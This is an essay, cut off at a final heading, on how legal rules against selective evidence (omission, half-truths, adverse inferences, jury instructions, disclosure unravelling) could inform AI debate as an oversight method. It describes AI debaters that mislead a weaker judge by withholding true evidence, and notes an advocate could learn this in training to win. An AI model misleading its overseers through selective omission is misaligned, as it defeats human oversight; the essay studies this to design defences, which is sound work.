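# Legal Safeguards Against Selective Evidence and What They Offer AI Debate

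## How can true evidence mislead, and why does this matter for AI debate?

Selective evidence is true evidence that someone presents while leaving out other evidence that would change the conclusion. A drug company can mislead without saying anything false by publishing its successful trials and withholding the failed ones. A lawyer can do the same by reading a jury one helpful sentence from a long letter.

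Courts have long faced this problem because trials leave the presentation of evidence to people whose job is to win. Legal safeguards include opposing counsel, rules that let one side complete the other's partial quotations, duties to hand over unfavourable material, and instructions to whoever decides the case. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. AI systems increasingly do work that people cannot easily check, and one proposed way to supervise them is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. The judge depends heavily on what the debaters choose to show.

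Two legal terms apply to both trials and AI debates. The fact-finder is whoever decides what is true, whether a jury, a trial judge, or the person or model judging a debate. An advocate is a party or system that is rewarded for persuading the fact-finder to accept its assigned side.

### Lies, half-truths and pure omissions

Suppose a man is selling a house whose cellar floods every winter. If he tells the buyer that the cellar stays dry all year, he is lying. If he truthfully says that an inspector found it dry in July, he is telling a half-truth, which is a true statement that misleads because it omits a needed qualification. If he never mentions the cellar, that is a pure omission.

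Selective evidence can take the form of a half-truth or a pure omission, and omissions are harder to challenge. The buyer can question a half-truth by pointing to the sentence about July and asking about the other months. If the seller says nothing, the buyer has no statement to question, and the silence is wrongful only if a rule required the seller to mention what was left out.

American securities law makes the same distinction. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether investors could sue a company for fraud over silence alone. Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which has a sulphur content close to 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents.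 In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued.

Item 303 is a regulation that requires companies to describe known trends likely to affect their results. Moab argued that violating it was enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the main anti-fraud rule. The justices unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) forbids false statements and the omission of material facts needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading. A court therefore has to find a statement before it can ask what was missing from it. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. She also cited an older example from contract law, in which a seller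 reveals that two new roads may run near his property but not that a third might cut through it.

Companies can face legal consequences for some pure omissions because rules specify in advance what they have to report. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document they file when they offer securities to the public, and the securities regulator can still enforce Item 303 itself.

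The Court declined to say when a statement becomes misleading as a half-truth, which is often the hard part in practice. Moab had insisted, understandably, that its own case was about half-truths. A company that describes its storage business, but not the rule that threatens one of the main things it stores, could be said to have spoken on the subject or not, depending on how narrowly one defines the subject.

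A year later, in *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Court considered the boundary between half-truths and lies. *Court rules for former Chicago alderman on “false statement” charges*, by the legal journalist Amy Howe, sets out the facts. Patrick Daley Thompson borrowed $219,000 in three loans from a small Chicago bank that later failed. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) was trying to recover the bank's money, and a loan servicer working for it sent Thompson an invoice for about $269,000, including interest. Thompson told the servicer and two FDIC contractors that he had borrowed $110,000, which was the amount of his first loan, and did not mention the other two loans. A jury convicted him of making false statements to influence the FDIC, and he served four months in prison.

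Thompson conceded that his statements may have been misleading but maintained that they were true, because he had borrowed $110,000 and then borrowed more. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about whether the statute covered true but misleading statements, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *US Supreme Court Further Constricts Fraud Prosecutions With Thompson Decision*. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a unanimous Court, held that it did not, because "false and misleading are two different things". His examples include a tennis player who says she won a championship when her opponent forfeited, and a surgeon who truthfully claims to have done a hundred operations when 99 of the patients died.

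This did not clear Thompson. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether a reasonable jury could find his words false, and Roberts added that context bears on that question. "I borrowed $110,000" sounds much like "I borrowed $110,000 and no more" when it is a reply to a bill for $269,000. Justice Jackson thought the jury had already settled the matter. Still, an AI developer could easily reproduce the gap in the statute. A checker that tests only whether each sentence is true would find a loan of $110,000 in the bank's records and pass the sentence.

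### The twelve-test example

A small calculation shows how far true evidence can move a fact-finder. Suppose someone runs twelve independent tests of a claim, and six favour it while six count against it. Each test has a 0.6 probability of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a 0.4 probability if it is false. A favourable result is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies the odds on the claim by 1.5. An unfavourable result divides the odds by 1.5.

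The fact-finder starts from even odds and updates on whatever reaches the table, as if nothing else existed:

| Results the fact-finder sees | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The six favourable ones | 1.5^6 = 11.4 to 1 | about 92% |
| The six favourable and three unfavourable ones | 1.5^3 = 3.4 to 1 | about 77% |
| The six unfavourable ones | 1 to 11.4 | about 8% |

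The evidence as a whole favors neither side, yet by selecting only from genuine reports, an advocate for the claim can raise a fact-finder's confidence in it to 92%, and an advocate against it can lower the same person's confidence to 8%. Even if the fact-finder also gets half of the results that the advocate for the claim left out, their confidence stays well above what the full record supports.

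The arithmetic in the second row would be correct if somebody had run only six tests and all six had favoured the claim. If the claim were false, that would happen only about 0.4% of the time (0.4^6). But an advocate with twelve tests to choose from will have at least six favourable results to show about a third of the time, even when the claim is false. The six reports look identical in both situations, so the fact-finder cannot tell from them whether they were selected from a larger set.

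Selection neglect is treating the evidence shown as if it were a fair sample of all the evidence. A warier fact-finder might reason that an advocate who had good results from the remaining tests would have reported them. This is sceptical inference, the conclusion that an advocate who shows nothing on a point probably has something unfavourable to hide. The fact-finder can draw this conclusion only if they suspect that there were other tests.

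### Language models as speakers and as listeners

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave twelve configurations of current language models six facts bearing on a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short summary. The instructions were either neutral or had the model write on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more people to enrol or invest. Across 160 scenarios, models given an institutional goal still included 98.85% of the favourable facts and 98.52% of the adverse ones. But all twelve configurations moved favourable facts earlier (eleven of them significantly) and shifted the wording towards the institution's goal.

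Strictly speaking, this is slanted presentation rather than selective evidence, since the summaries kept almost all the facts. The result is at most mildly reassuring about omission, because six short facts fit easily into a summary and nobody was rewarding these models for winning. A debater with a large body of evidence and a tight length limit has to leave most of it out, and the reward for winning affects which parts it omits.

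Models also seem vulnerable to being misled by true evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models collections of truthful fragments about real news events, assembled to suggest a conclusion that no single fragment established. Twelve of the models each accepted more than 65% of the suggested conclusions. In one case, the fragments placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he was the first victim, although nothing it had seen gave the order of the deaths.

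Acceptance stayed above 50% both when several copies of a model voted and when another model reviewed the same material. The reviewers could have noticed the missing link, but they had no new evidence to fill it and no opponent to point it out, as there is supposed to be in an AI debate.

### From the trial to AI debate

In an adversarial trial, the usual form in the United States and England, the parties gather most of the evidence, not the court. Each side's lawyers look for documents and witnesses, choose which to use, and present them in court, where the other side can question the witnesses and call its own. A judge rules on questions of law, including what the jury may hear. The fact-finder, usually a jury but sometimes the judge, then decides what happened. It does not investigate, so it will normally never learn of a document that neither side brings to court.

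Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with a similar division of labour as a way of training AI systems. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
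5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one system's gain is the other's loss, so training pushes each of them to raise its own chance of winning.

Their example is choosing where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way until the first system points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one system has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of the considerations. A debate follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that two strong opponents will steer it to the points that decide the question.

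Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives some grounds for that hope. Imagine a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. If one AI system gives it an answer with a supporting proof, it can also answer questions in NP, the class whose proofs it can check. Irving and colleagues showed that with two opposing debaters, a polynomial number of turns and optimal play, the judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

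Counting prime numbers shows how this can work. Suppose the first debater states how many primes there are below 2^100, a range far too large to search, and how many are in each half of it. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The first debater then splits that half and gives a count for each part, and they repeat the process. After about a hundred rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and do one small test of whether that number is prime.

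The 2018 paper presents these results as analogies, and they rest on strong assumptions. One is that the honest debater can simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out this requirement and presents protocols in which a polynomial number is enough.

The assumption that both debaters can get the evidence they need matters more for selective evidence. It holds in the prime-counting debate, where either debater can compute whatever it needs and the dispute always ends at a fact the judge can check. It often fails for evidence about the world. If only one debater knows that six further tests exist, the other cannot point to them. Irving and colleagues accept this limit in their own terms, saying that it is useless to debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

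"AI Safety via Debate" rests its whole approach on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The matching claim for selective evidence would be that it is harder to mislead by leaving something out than to put it back. The first claim does not imply the second. One contrary fact can expose a lie, but the twelve-test example contains no false statement. The opponent has to bring in the other six results, or at least convince the judge that they exist.

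The 2018 paper discusses a related problem. Under its rules, a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's points, which the paper concedes is awkward when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence. It suggests having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. That would not help with the twelve tests, because an advocate could give every favourable result its proper weight of 1.5 and still leave the judge at 92%. The paper also suggests that judges punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has revealed it. This is more relevant, but it works only if the opponent knows what evidence was left out.

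A debater resembles a legal advocate more closely in some versions of debate than in others. In the original proposal, the systems choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. Irving and colleagues contrast this with legal argument, where lawyers cannot choose their side. Experiments often assign the sides instead, because researchers want to see whether the honest side wins. The image game in the 2018 paper assigned sides, and its debaters could not misreport a pixel but could choose which pixels to reveal.

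*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a FAR.AI talk, describes a version of debate in which the reward depends on the judge's confidence. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the debater for A gets a small positive reward and its opponent a small negative one. To discourage fabrication, debaters are expected to back factual claims with evidence such as scientific papers or code that the judge can run. This is sensible, but it does much less to prevent selective evidence, since an advocate in the twelve-test example could meet the requirement by attaching all six favourable reports.

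Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. In the twelve-test example, a consultant can leave a judge who ignores how the evidence was selected at 92% or 8%, depending only on which side the experimenter assigned. If an opponent holds the other six results and has room to present them, the same judge returns to 50%. This is the basic reason to expect debate to help, but experiments are needed to show how far real debates achieve this.

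### The comparison with evidence law

A 2020 forum post suggested that people designing AI debates should study the law of evidence, the rules about what a fact-finder may hear. Its reasoning was that courts are among the few places where people hold very high-stakes debates under detailed limits on the debaters, with the declared purpose of finding the truth. American courts admit relevant evidence by default, and evidence is relevant if it makes some fact that matters even slightly more or less probable. Most of the rules are exceptions to that default, and many exist because fact-finders make mistakes. A judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger that it will mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Other rules restrict evidence of a person's character and reports of what someone said outside court.

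The post proposed that designers treat the exceptions as a list, built up over long experience, of the kinds of argument that tend to mislead fact-finders, and watch for the same kinds in AI debate. It also proposed using such rules to structure the debate, either by training debaters not to make certain arguments or by having a mediator screen them out before the judge sees them.

A commenter asked why we should think evidence rules had evolved towards truth. The commenter noted that the rules might have come to serve the legal system's purposes better, but those purposes have a complicated relationship with truth, and the people who changed the rules could have been wrong about which evidence misleads. The author replied that truth is the stated goal of the federal rules and explains most of them, though some, such as the privilege protecting what clients tell their lawyers, serve other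 ends. This reasonably answers the worry about purposes but does not fully answer the worry about mistakes, because a stated goal shows what the drafters were trying to do, not whether they succeeded. Finding that out requires looking at how fact-finders respond to particular kinds of evidence.

Both proposals have a more specific problem with selective evidence. They address arguments that a debater makes but perhaps should not, and they do so by keeping something from the judge. A mediator who screened the six favourable test reports one by one would find each genuine and relevant, and would let all six through.

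## Do fact-finders allow for evidence they have not seen, and do instructions help?

A mediator who checks evidence item by item cannot catch selective evidence, so much depends on whether the fact-finder allows for what is missing. A careful juror who has heard only the plaintiff could be less confident until the defendant has spoken. In experiments, most people are too confident after hearing one side, even when researchers have told them plainly that they are hearing half of the dispute. Making them think about the other side helps a good deal, but the instructions that courts give mostly serve other purposes.

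### People who know they have heard one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students six short written legal cases adapted from real ones. Each case had a neutral background paragraph, a set of arguments for the plaintiff and a set for the defendant. One group, the "jurors", read everything and voted individually. The other students read either the background alone or the background with one side's arguments, and estimated how many of twenty jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

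These students had ample opportunity to correct for what they had not read. The experimenters told them repeatedly that the jurors had seen both sides, and that chance alone had decided which side each student would see. The arguments also added no facts to the background. In one case, union representative David Thornton sued a drugstore for false arrest because the manager had called the police when Thornton refused to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Students had already read in the background that the union contract let the store demand that he stop, and that the store had never enforced this provision before. A student who read only Thornton's arguments could easily have guessed the store's.

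Even so, students who had read the plaintiff's arguments predicted an average of 12.3 votes out of 20 for the plaintiff, and students who had read the defendant's predicted 9.5. The jurors predicted 11.3.

Students who had read one side were also slightly more confident. Everyone gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number of votes, and a narrower range means more confidence. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes among those who had read one side and 11.1 among those who had read both. The difference is small, but students who lacked half the arguments had more to be uncertain about, so their ranges should have been wider. Their accuracy didn't justify the extra confidence either. Students who had read only the plaintiff's side were less accurate than the jurors, and those who had read only the defendant's side were about equally accurate. Brenner and colleagues think that people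 are more confident when the arguments they have read fit together, which is less likely when they have read both sides.

The gap was larger when the arguments were longer and spoken. The 203 students in Experiment 3 watched videos of actors playing lawyers, who spoke for nearly four minutes a side. Students predicted 12.6 votes for the plaintiff after hearing only the plaintiff's lawyer, 7.7 after hearing only the defendant's, and 9.9 after hearing both.

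It also varied a lot between cases. In Experiment 1 it ranged from half a vote to almost six votes, and it was widest where the jurors were evenly split and both sides had persuasive arguments. This is bad for oversight, because judges most need help on close questions.

Some of the gap may be reasonable. Readers should raise their estimate for the plaintiff if the plaintiff's arguments are better than they expected, and lower it if the defendant's are. Two sensible groups that read opposite sides could therefore reach different estimates.

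Experiment 4 suggests that this is not the main explanation. All 149 students read only one side of the same two civil cases that the actors had argued. Half made the usual prediction. The other half first ticked one of five boxes, from "much weaker" to "much stronger", to say how strong they expected the missing side's arguments to be. The gap between readers of the plaintiff's arguments and readers of the defendant's was 7.1 votes without this step and 2.7 with it. Ticking a box gave the students no new information, so the larger gap should have remained if it had been a reasonable response to the arguments.

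The ratings averaged 2.8, where 3 meant equal strength, so when asked, students judged the missing side to be nearly as strong as the side they had read. They had apparently not considered it when making their predictions. However, Brenner and colleagues measured the gap in this experiment and did not show that the predictions came closer to the actual vote.

Their results also concern missing arguments rather than missing facts. A student could work out the drugstore's arguments from the background, but no one could infer the results of unseen tests that way.

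### Why the missing evidence drops out

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, studied missing facts, in a setting where the correct allowance for them was a matter of arithmetic. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. The task had four steps:

1. The participant saw one of the six numbers.
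2. The participant guessed whether the average was above or below 100.
3. A computerised information source showed more of the numbers. It showed every remaining number on the same side of 100 as the participant's guess, and added numbers from the other side only if it needed them to reach a minimum of three.
4. The participant estimated the average.

Participants knew these rules and had to pass a quiz on them. In one task the first number was 150, which led participants to guess high, and the source then showed 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But the source would have shown any other number above 100, so the two missing numbers must both be below 100, and such numbers average 70. The right estimate is therefore (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70)/6 = 110.

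A control group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the missing ones, so they had the same information, but all of it was on the screen. Their median estimate was 110, the correct answer. Participants who had to work out the missing numbers gave a median estimate of 120, halfway between the correct answer and the average of the numbers they could see.

Enke expressed this as a score that is 0 for a correct estimate and 1 for an estimate that ignores the missing numbers. Across eight such tasks, the score was 0.4 to 0.6 higher in the group with missing numbers than in the control group. But only about half of the participants followed a consistent method, and 87% of those either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them.

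Enke used several variations to examine why, and concluded that the missing numbers mostly did not come to mind. Almost 80% of the participants who were asked could correctly say what a number above or below 100 was worth on average, so most of them could do the sums. When the source chose at random which numbers to show, many people still averaged only the visible ones, although there was no longer any selection to misunderstand.

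Harder arithmetic made this worse. Enke compared two versions of the task in which, after a high first guess, every missing number had to be a 70. In one version, a participant might see 130 four times, and in the other they might see 150, 104, 148 and 114. The correction was equally easy in both, but people with the messier numbers neglected the missing ones more, by 0.2 to 0.3 on Enke's scale. A judge working hard to follow technical evidence may similarly have less attention left for what is missing from it.

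Enke also tried a one-line hint, which told participants to pay attention to the numbers that the source did not show. The median neglect score fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and the mean from 0.50 to 0.30. Some people evidently needed only the reminder, while others kept making the mistake. Participants who had completed six practice tasks, with feedback on the right answer and their earnings after each one, did no better afterwards than people without the practice.

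In an earlier set of similar experiments, Enke let participants revise their estimates after seeing those of two other people who had received the same selected numbers. Participants mostly kept their original estimates. This gives less reason to hope that a panel will correct its members, at least when they have all seen the same selection.

The information source in these experiments followed a fixed rule and had nothing to gain. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) replaced it with a person. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. In principle, receivers should counter this by treating silence as a sign of unfavourable information, but without repeated feedback many were not sceptical enough.

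The senders seem to have known this. How much each sender withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and these expectations were accurate on average. If a judge under-reacts to silence, an AI advocate could likewise learn in training to withhold evidence because doing so wins more often, even if no one intended it.

Jin and colleagues' result leaves more room for learning than Enke's, since they found too little scepticism specifically where repeated feedback was absent. The difference may come from the task or from the amount of practice. Judges in real cases rarely get such feedback, because they seldom see the missing documents after the verdict.

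A capable opponent or source may also make selection neglect more harmful. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), people playing an investment game learned from the outcomes of other people's investments. They showed strong selection neglect, and it was more severe when those other people were more sophisticated.

### What judges tell jurors

Some of the best-known jury instructions try to reduce the effect of evidence that jurors have seen, and do not address missing evidence. A limiting instruction tells jurors to use a piece of evidence only for a particular purpose or against a particular party. Federal Rule of Evidence 105 requires the judge to give one, if a party asks in time, when the rules allow the evidence for one purpose but not another. For instance, a judge may tell jurors to consider a defendant's old fraud conviction in deciding whether to believe his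 testimony, but not as proof that he committed the fraud he is now on trial for. An instruction to disregard goes further and tells jurors to ignore something that they should not have heard.

The missing-witness instruction does concern absent evidence. It permits an adverse inference, meaning that the fact-finder may assume missing evidence was unfavourable to the party who failed to produce it. The usual American authority is *Graves v. United States* (1893), a murder case in which the prosecutor pointed out to the jury that the defendant's wife was not in the courtroom. The Supreme Court stated the general rule that if a party has it "peculiarly within his power" to produce a witness who could explain what happened, and does not, the law presumes that the testimony would have hurt him. But the Court reversed the conviction because a wife could not then testify for or against her husband,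 so he could not have produced her evidence and her absence was not evidence against him.

That outcome shows how much the inference depends on who controls the witness. If either side could have called her, her absence doesn't count against one side more than the other. In *Herbert v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1990), a federal appeals court said the instruction no longer belonged in federal civil trials, though other courts still allow it. The court's main reason was that modern procedure lets each side find and question the other's potential witnesses.

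For lost electronic evidence, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets stricter conditions. It applies when a party should have kept electronic information for a lawsuit but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. Under Rule 37(e)(2), the judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information before telling jurors that they may or must presume it was unfavourable to that party. Even gross negligence is not enough. Some courts had previously allowed the instruction for negligence, but the committee that drafted the 2015 version of the rule rejected this approach, reasoning that information lost through negligence might have favoured either side, so presuming it was unfavourable could tip a trial in a way the information itself never would have.

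The twelve-test example illustrates the committee's point. Suppose a company ran all twelve tests but shows only nine results, six favourable and three unfavourable, because a disk failure destroyed the other three. If the failure had nothing to do with the results, the fact-finder can infer nothing from the missing ones, and the right level of confidence is 77%. A fact-finder who presumes that all three were unfavourable would be only 50% confident.

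Judges can also discuss the evidence themselves. In England and Wales, the judge in a criminal jury trial sums up before the jury retires, explaining the law and reviewing the main evidence on each side. Federal judges in the United States may also comment on the evidence, although many states restrict the practice. Cases such as *Quercia v. United States* (1933) limit what federal judges may say. The trial judge in that case told jurors that the defendant had wiped his hands while testifying and that this was almost always a sign of lying. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because a judge may analyse the evidence but may not add to it. A judge can therefore point out that nobody called the company's accountant, but cannot tell the jury what the accountant would have said.

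English judges also routinely tell juries to decide the case on the evidence they have heard and not to speculate about evidence they have not heard. This is sensible, because jurors may guess wrongly about what the missing evidence would show. But the instruction also discourages them from allowing for missing evidence, which Brenner and colleagues' students failed to do, and jurors may infer something from a gap only in the exceptional cases where a judge permits it. A prompt that told an AI judge to rely only on the debate transcript would have the same drawback.

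### Whether jurors follow instructions

Psychologists have mostly studied instructions to disregard evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively remove its influence. Jurors complied somewhat better when the judge explained why the evidence was inadmissible. When the judge admitted evidence over an objection, the dispute seemed to make jurors give it more weight.

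Limiting instructions do not have a better record. *§ 8.06 Effectiveness of Limiting Instructions*, a section of a legal textbook, reports that most studies cast doubt on whether they work and that some find they backfire. It also notes that *Bruton v. United States* (1968) was one of the few cases in which the Supreme Court declined to assume that jurors follow instructions. The case concerned one defendant's confession, which also implicated another.

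Instructions can also fail because jurors don't remember them. In one experiment in *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge warned mock jurors about misinformation, but the warning had no effect on their memory errors or decisions. When asked to summarise the judge's instructions in their own words, only 6.5% of participants mentioned the warning, and a quarter said they did not remember it even when asked about it directly. Judges may also have trouble disregarding information, despite their professional training. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, a study of judges by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, refers in its subtitle to "the difficulty of deliberately disregarding".

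Despite these findings, instructions about missing evidence may still work. An instruction to disregard evidence requires people to put something vivid out of their minds, and the effort may keep it there. Brenner and colleagues' rating question and Enke's hint prompted people to consider something they had overlooked, which seems to be easier.

The distinction matters even more for AI. If a model judge sees something it should not have seen, the people running the debate can delete the passage and start again with a fresh copy of the model, but this remedy does not work when a passage was left out.

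Some of the work on disregarding evidence is still useful here because it shows what makes an instruction effective. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, tested four additions to the standard instruction: making mock jurors suspicious of why someone had introduced the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to ignore it, having them commit to ignoring it, and asking them to advise future jurors on how to ignore it. The additions worked best together. In a second experiment, using a hypothetical murder trial, jurors who received all four convicted less often than those who received only the standard instruction.

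An intervention should bring the conviction rate down to that of jurors who never heard the evidence. Pushing it any lower would replace one bias with another. Any instruction that makes fact-finders more suspicious of gaps in the evidence could overcorrect in the same way.

Two of the four additions, substantive reasons and suspicion, seem especially relevant to missing evidence. A substantive reason tells jurors why an item is a poor guide to the truth, for instance that a wiretap is unreliable, and not just that the police obtained it illegally. Selective evidence allows a very good substantive reason. A warning that "the six reports you have seen may be six out of twelve" explains exactly what is wrong with taking them at face value. Suspicion is harder for a court to raise because, as Sandberg and colleagues point out, a judge who questioned one side's motives would give that side grounds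 for appeal, so it has to come from the opposing lawyer. The designers of an AI debate face no such rule and can tell the judge that both debaters are rewarded for winning.

Far fewer experiments have tested instructions that invite jurors to draw an inference from missing evidence. Neither Steblay and colleagues' results nor Sandberg and colleagues' can show how jurors respond to a missing-witness instruction, because a juror who resists one kind of instruction may welcome another. For example, a juror who already wonders about the accountant's absence might welcome permission to hold it against the company, and might then give it too much weight.

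### Do model judges discount for what is missing?

There is little direct evidence on language models. The closest comes from Hu and colleagues, who also tested a remedy for models' tendency to accept conclusions that true fragments only suggest. Giving models the results of an automatic check for direct support made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate. This is encouraging because it shows that a structured check can change a model's verdict on the same material. But a check for support detects weak links in the evidence presented, and the six favourable reports in the twelve-test example have none.

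A closer test would adapt Enke's design. Researchers could give a model judge the six favourable results, tell it that the advocate had run twelve tests and would show every favourable one, and ask for a probability. As a control, they could show another copy of the model all twelve results. Both copies would have the same information, and the correct answer for both is 50%. If the control copy answered 50% and the first copy answered 92%, the model would be neglecting selection.

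The experiment would also need a condition in which the advocate really had run only six tests, all of them favourable. The right answer in that condition is 92%, and a model that still discounted the evidence would have no reason to do so. This condition is important because a prompt can easily make a model more sceptical in every case, which would look like an improvement if evidence were always missing.

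Based on the human results, researchers could also make the visible evidence longer and more technical while keeping the correction equally simple, or compare a one-line warning with a form that the model has to complete. Models may not behave like people here. A model does not get tired of arithmetic the way a laboratory participant might, and it may find the right formula as soon as a prompt mentions selection. But it may also follow an instruction to judge only the evidence in front of it more literally than a juror would.

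### Which instruction could carry over

A designer of AI debate could borrow a general warning that evidence may be missing, a required estimate of the unseen side, or a fixed adverse inference against whichever side failed to produce evidence. The warning is the easiest to add, and Enke's hint shows that one line can work. But Enke's participants knew that there were six numbers and how the source chose which to show, so once they thought of the missing numbers, they could calculate how to account for them. A judge who sees six test reports and a warning that there may be others still does not know how many others to allow for.

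The other two options give the judge something to calculate with, and they are weak in different situations. The table below uses the crudest form of the estimate, in which the judge always assumes that the two sides are equally strong. Under the adverse inference, the judge counts every result they know is missing as unfavourable.

| What happened | Correct probability | Ignoring what is missing | Assuming equally strong sides | Counting known missing results as unfavourable |
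|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve tests, and the advocate withheld six unfavourable results | 50% | 92% | 50% | 50% |
| Only six tests, all favourable | 92% | 92% | 50% | 92% |
| Twelve tests, six favourable and three unfavourable results shown, three lost by accident | 77% | 77% | 50% | 50% |

Always assuming that the unseen side is equally strong protects the judge from a selective advocate, but only by disregarding all the evidence presented, including an honest advocate's. An estimate of the unseen evidence is useful only if it can differ from case to case. The students in Brenner and colleagues' study could make such an estimate because the background told them what the dispute was about. A model judge would need similar information, such as how many studies people normally run on a question of this kind, or what records a company in this position would keep. If it concluded that the unseen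 side probably had four unfavourable results against the advocate's six favourable ones, its confidence would fall from 92% to 69%.

A required estimate therefore looks like the best default, particularly in consultancy, where the judge is in almost the same position as a student who has read only Thornton's arguments. Before giving a verdict, the judge would have to write down what a well-informed opponent would probably have shown and how strong it would be. Unlike a warning, which a juror may forget, a written estimate leaves a record that people can check against the full evidence in test cases, to see whether the model's estimates are accurate and whether they change its verdicts. In a two-sided debate, the judge would have to estimate what neither debater showed, which is harder because it can no longer just imagine the other side.

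A fixed adverse inference should apply only in narrower circumstances, much as it does in court. The last column of the table is right in the first two rows only because the judge knows how many tests there were, and it is wrong in the third because it treats an accident as concealment. Under *Graves* and Rule 37(e)(2), courts address these difficulties by considering whether the party controlled the evidence and, for lost electronic data, whether it meant to keep the other side from using it. An AI system's intent is hard to establish, but it is more practical to check whether the system had the result and left it out, which a log of the files it opened could show.

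Without such a log, both sides could also abuse a fixed penalty. A debater could accuse its opponent of hiding tests that nobody had run, and the opponent could not easily prove that they did not exist. And if the penalty applied only to results that the judge knew about, an advocate with twelve tests would do best to hide how many it had run.

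## When does competition between advocates bring out the whole truth?

Since about 1980, economists have modelled advocates who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. In the simplest models, an advocate discloses everything if the fact-finder is suspicious enough, so the fact-finder does not need an opposing advocate. That result depends on the fact-finder knowing what evidence exists. If the fact-finder does not know, an opponent can help a great deal, as long as they can get the missing evidence and gain by showing it.

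### Why an advocate might disclose everything

Suppose a laboratory has scored a product from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely, and given the seller a certificate of the score. The seller can show the certificate or withhold it, but cannot alter it. The buyer knows the certificate exists, and pays more the higher she expects the score to be.

1. If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would assume the average score of 5. Sellers with a 6 or more would then do better by showing their certificates.
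2. Once they do, a silent seller must have a score between 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 now gain by disclosing.
3. The remaining silent sellers have a 0, 1 or 2, which averages 1, so the seller with a 2 discloses.
4. That leaves 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the seller with a 1 discloses.
5. Only a seller with a 0 has no reason to disclose, and the buyer can work out the score from the silence.

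Economists call this unravelling. By the end, the buyer correctly assumes that a seller who stays silent has the worst possible score, because any seller with a better one would gain by showing it.

Milgrom (1981) proved a more general version in *Good News and Bad News*. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data and may be as vague as he likes, as long as he says nothing false. If he says that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, a wary buyer would conclude that it does not exceed it by much.

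The proof starts from the fact that the salesman could always disclose everything, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. But if the buyer understands his strategy, her estimates must average out to the true average quality. Since they are never too low and are right on average, they cannot be too high either, so she ends up with the estimate she would have made from the full data. Milgrom credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

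Milgrom also points out that this assumes the buyer can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know", so she can detect any concealment. He suggested relaxing this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea. A fact-finder is in that situation when she sees six test reports and does not know how many tests were run.

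### When the fact-finder does not know what evidence exists

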